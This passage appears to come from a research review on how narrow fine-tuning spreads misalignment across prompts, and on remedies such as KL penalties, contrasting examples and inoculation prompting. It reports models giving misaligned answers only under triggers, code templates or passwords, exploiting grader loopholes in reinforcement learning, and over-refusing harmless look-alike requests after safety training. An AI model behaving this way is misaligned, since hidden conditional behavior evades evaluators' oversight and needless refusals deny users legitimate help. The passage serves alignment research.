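A change may spread to other prompts because the network cannot represent a narrower one, or because training produces a broad solution even though a narrow one exists. Interventions can help separate these causes. If a method stops the spread and keeps the trained behavior without adding capacity, the network could already represent the narrow policy, but ordinary training did not produce it.

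Two remedies fail this test. Zhang and colleagues found no narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule, and Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. The test doesn't apply to two others. Sampling directly from the tilted posterior doesn't change the weights, and OpenAI's removal of the reward for creature words eliminated the cause of the habit rather than only limiting its spread.

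### Contrasting examples

The simplest intervention is to add examples that show where the behavior should not occur. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce a model that is misaligned only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appears in the user's message. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of this kind from 6,000 requests with a marker, answered with insecure code, and 6,000 without one, answered with secure code. The trained model gave misaligned answers only when the marker was present.

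The two-number network behaves the same way when training covers both prompts, because the second prompt then has its own target. But contrasting examples confine a change only with respect to the feature that varies between them. With the marker present, the model was still misaligned on questions unrelated to code.

A trigger can also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in the training data. They then asked the model the eight open-ended questions, both without a system prompt and with one that told it to answer inside a code template.

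| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned, no system prompt | Misaligned, code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when chat made up only a tenth of the data, the misalignment nearly vanished from the usual test but remained common under the template. A shared posterior over characters can fit this result only if some characters are malicious around code and harmless elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues suggest a similar idea, called "conditional personas".

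The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also retested the security-class control, in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions were worded like the training requests. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose did not prevent misalignment but confined it to questions that resembled the training requests.

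### Penalties on trained and outside prompts

A KL penalty on the training prompts contains no term for any other prompt. In the two-number network, training on A alone ended at s = c = 1 and raised the probability of B's first answer to 0.73. The penalty on A depends only on s + c, so it would be the same at s = 0 and c = 2, where B's probabilities would not have changed. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 limits the rise on B to 0.62, but it also lowers the probability of A's first answer from 0.88 to 0.73.

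Suppose the objective also subtracts μ times the KL divergence of B's answers from the reference policy. For any positive μ, the optimum is then s = 0 and c = 2, so B stays at 0.50 and A reaches its full 0.88. With only the shared logit, the optimum is s = 1/(β + μ), so a larger μ keeps B closer to 0.50 but also lowers A. A trade-off that persists however long training runs is therefore a sign of limited capacity.

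In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice with a KL penalty of this second kind, computed on about 300 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. Adding the same examples to the training data instead slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them extra weight improved alignment but weakened the medical behavior. The KL penalty gave one of the best combinations of alignment and medical behavior, probably because it compares the model's whole distribution with the original model's, while training on the examples only teaches the model to imitate particular answers.

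Some trade-off remained, but longer training with the penalty reduced it. This suggests that unfinished optimization caused at least part of the trade-off.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested several defenses, including a penalty on the training prompts, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised training on bad medical advice.

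| Defense | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| KL penalty on the training prompts | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 5% added harmless examples, chosen at random | 4.42% | 52.00% |
| 5% added harmless examples, chosen by score | 1.48% | 52.35% |
| System prompt requesting evil behavior | 9.75% | 52.47% |

On all four datasets, the KL penalty cut misalignment on general questions by more than 90%, but it also cut the narrow behavior by 31 to 62%. This is better than we would expect from the two-number network. The penalty lowered the log-odds of misaligned answers by 2.7 on general questions and by only 0.7 on medical questions, perhaps because it also discouraged changes in tone and wording that the bad advice did not require.

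The penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary training reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while training with the penalty never exceeded 1%. But the penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese.

The examples chosen by score give the clearest evidence about the cause. Kaczér and colleagues selected harmless answers that were much more likely under the original model than under models misaligned by training on other subjects, and they removed refusals. Adding these examples cut the spread of misalignment by 93% and left the medical behavior intact. The same number of trainable weights was therefore enough for the network to give bad medical advice while answering the general test questions well, but ordinary training did not produce that result. Each figure comes from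 a single run, and the test questions may miss misalignment that appears only with a cue.

### Reversal with a few good examples

After insecure-code training, GPT-4o recovered quickly when Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on only 140 good examples, four per step. Secure code worked slightly better than health advice and left only one ambiguous answer. Wang and colleagues put full recovery at about 200 examples, far fewer than an exact posterior would need if good and bad answers were equally strong evidence.

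This speed suggests the broad change is easy to shift, but it doesn't show that the weights returned to their original values. Some of the other misaligned behaviors that Wang and colleagues measured were still not fully back to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

The two-number network reproduces this difference. After training on A alone, correcting B changes only s, and returning s to zero leaves the probability of A's first answer at 0.73. Correcting A lowers both s and c and returns the first answer's probability to 0.50 on both prompts. Training on health advice may likewise have corrected what the network shares between subjects but left part of what is specific to code.

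Later training can also leave a change that shows up mainly when the prompt contains a particular cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. The chat training removed most of the misalignment, even on prompts that used the code template. The misalignment rate on those prompts was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the template.

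The speed of recovery may depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that 40 examples of safe financial advice sharply reduced misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and that the model then resisted a second round of bad advice. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the recovered model could become misaligned again. They used a different model and different data from Wang and colleagues, so their finding doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but the GPT-4o experiment needs the same length control.

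### Training prompts that request the behavior

Another method, called inoculation prompting, leaves the bad answers in the training data and changes the prompts to ask for them. The prompts used at test time don't include this request. Tan and colleagues introduced the method, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in separate papers that are both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals. They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets that cause broad misalignment, including insecure code. This almost eliminated the broad misalignment, but the models still showed the narrow behavior when that instruction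 was absent. As in the experiment with selected examples, the network could keep the narrow behavior without the broad misalignment.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the bad answer less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model everywhere. In the one-step formula for supervised training, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the target token's logit is 1 minus the token's current probability. If a request raises that probability from 1% to 80%, the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.20, and the effect on other prompts through the tangent kernel shrinks with it.

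Several results support this explanation:

- A placebo prompt that resembled a working one but did not mention the flawed code had no protective effect.
- Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on such an association worked after this lesson but not before it.
- Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly different requests produced the unwanted behavior before training. This predicted how well the requests worked, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases.

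The fifth case does not fit, because none of the requests made the base model Qwen2-7B cheat on coding tests before training, yet all of them worked better than adding a safety instruction only at test time. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that such prompts often fail to produce the requested behavior. The request may work partly as a trigger, giving the network a feature that separates training prompts from ordinary ones. Small changes in wording can also matter. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence starting with "Respond".

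All of these experiments used supervised training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning, with training prompts that hinted at a loophole in the grader. Two Qwen models exploited the loophole at rates near 100% during training and almost never after the researchers removed the hint. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues trained models under an expert-programmer prompt that did not ask for cheating, and those models also cheated under other prompts. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. The form of the intervention also matters, since *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not protect models from the misalignment that reward hacking causes.

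### Separating harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them

Safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests may also make it refuse harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found that the tangent kernel between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes was large and stayed fairly stable throughout safety training. They tried to reduce it before safety training began.

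Contrastive refinement uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 look-alikes. It trains the lower layers to move the two groups' activations apart at a middle layer, while the later layers stay frozen. Ordinary safety training follows. The comparison method puts the look-alikes and suitable answers directly into the safety data. The look-alikes in the table come from OR-Bench, which was not used for training.

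| Model | Training | Look-alikes answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | standard | 72% | 72% |
| | look-alikes added to data | 69% | 77% |
| | contrastive refinement first | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | standard | 34% | 95% |
| | look-alikes added to data | 53% | 95% |
| | contrastive refinement first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | standard | 59% | 93% |
| | look-alikes added to data | 59% | 91% |
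| | contrastive refinement first | 85% | 91% |

The kernel between the two groups fell substantially after refinement, and refusals then spread less. This is the most direct test of the kernel explanation, because Lu and colleagues changed the similarity first and kept the later training the same. But they measured only the kernel's overall size, which doesn't show whether an update on one prompt raises or lowers refusals on another. They also measured it on XSTest, the benchmark that supplied the look-alikes for refinement.

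Refinement had side effects. A grader preferred the refined model's answers to the standard model's in about 46% of comparisons for the two larger models, and accuracy on one set of science questions fell by 3 to 6 points.

### Lost transfer and unprotected prompts

Confining a change to its own prompts can also prevent useful transfer. A strong penalty that held a model to its original answers on other problems would have prevented the gains from training on one algebra problem. Even a penalty applied only to the training problems can lower accuracy. When Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics with reinforcement learning, accuracy reached 90.7% without a KL penalty and 87.7% with β = 0.1.

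A developer also has to know which prompts need protection. In one of Azarbal and colleagues' experiments, training on problems about greatest common divisors made a model agree with users' mistakes on several subjects. Examples of correcting users protected against this only on the kind of problem they covered.

An average can hide the prompts that changed most. If the average divergence over 1,000 protected prompts is 0.01 nats, a single prompt could account for all of it with a divergence of 10. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, use an average limit on purpose, so that later fine-tuning may change some prompts a great deal. They train the model beforehand to keep its reward under the worst such change. Within that limit, the worst policy is a tilted posterior with the sign of the reward reversed, proportional to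 π(y|x) exp(−r(x,y)/λ), and training maximizes

E_x[ −λ log E_{y∼π} exp(−r(x,y)/λ) ] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The first term favors consistent rewards. With λ = 0.5, a policy that always earns a reward of 0.5 scores 0.50 on that term, and one that earns 0 half the time and 1 the other half scores 0.28. After later fine-tuning on code, a mathematics model trained this way had 22% higher accuracy on the MATH benchmark than one trained with GRPO. The method requires a reward for the behavior worth keeping, but not a list of future prompts.

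### Changes hidden behind triggers

A model trained on bad behavior under a prompt that requests it can still show that behavior under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the evil-assistant prompt. The trained model looked aligned with no system prompt, but it gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model did not give such answers under the same prompts.

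A second experiment trained GPT-4.1 on facts from Hitler's biography. When the training prompts included no instruction to adopt a character, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name. Adding a training prompt instructing the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing reduced this to almost zero, but using the same prompt at test time raised it to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, which is worded much like the training prompt but has the opposite meaning, brought the claim back at a substantial rate.

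Training on the model's own answers, as reinforcement learning does, seems to help somewhat to keep a change confined to its prompt. After GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers under the original training prompt 11.6% of the time if the wrong answers were its own and 21.6% if they came from another model. When trained on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under similar or opposite prompts. Qwen3-32B showed no comparable benefit.

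Internal measurements can reveal some of these changes. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps a small set of clean examples under ordinary, varied prompts and adds a request for the bad behavior only to the remaining examples. The trained model misbehaves less under prompts that don't ask for it and keeps more of the desired behavior, but it still misbehaves when a prompt explicitly asks it to. In a variant where the request depends on a password, the model misbehaves mostly when the prompt contains that password.
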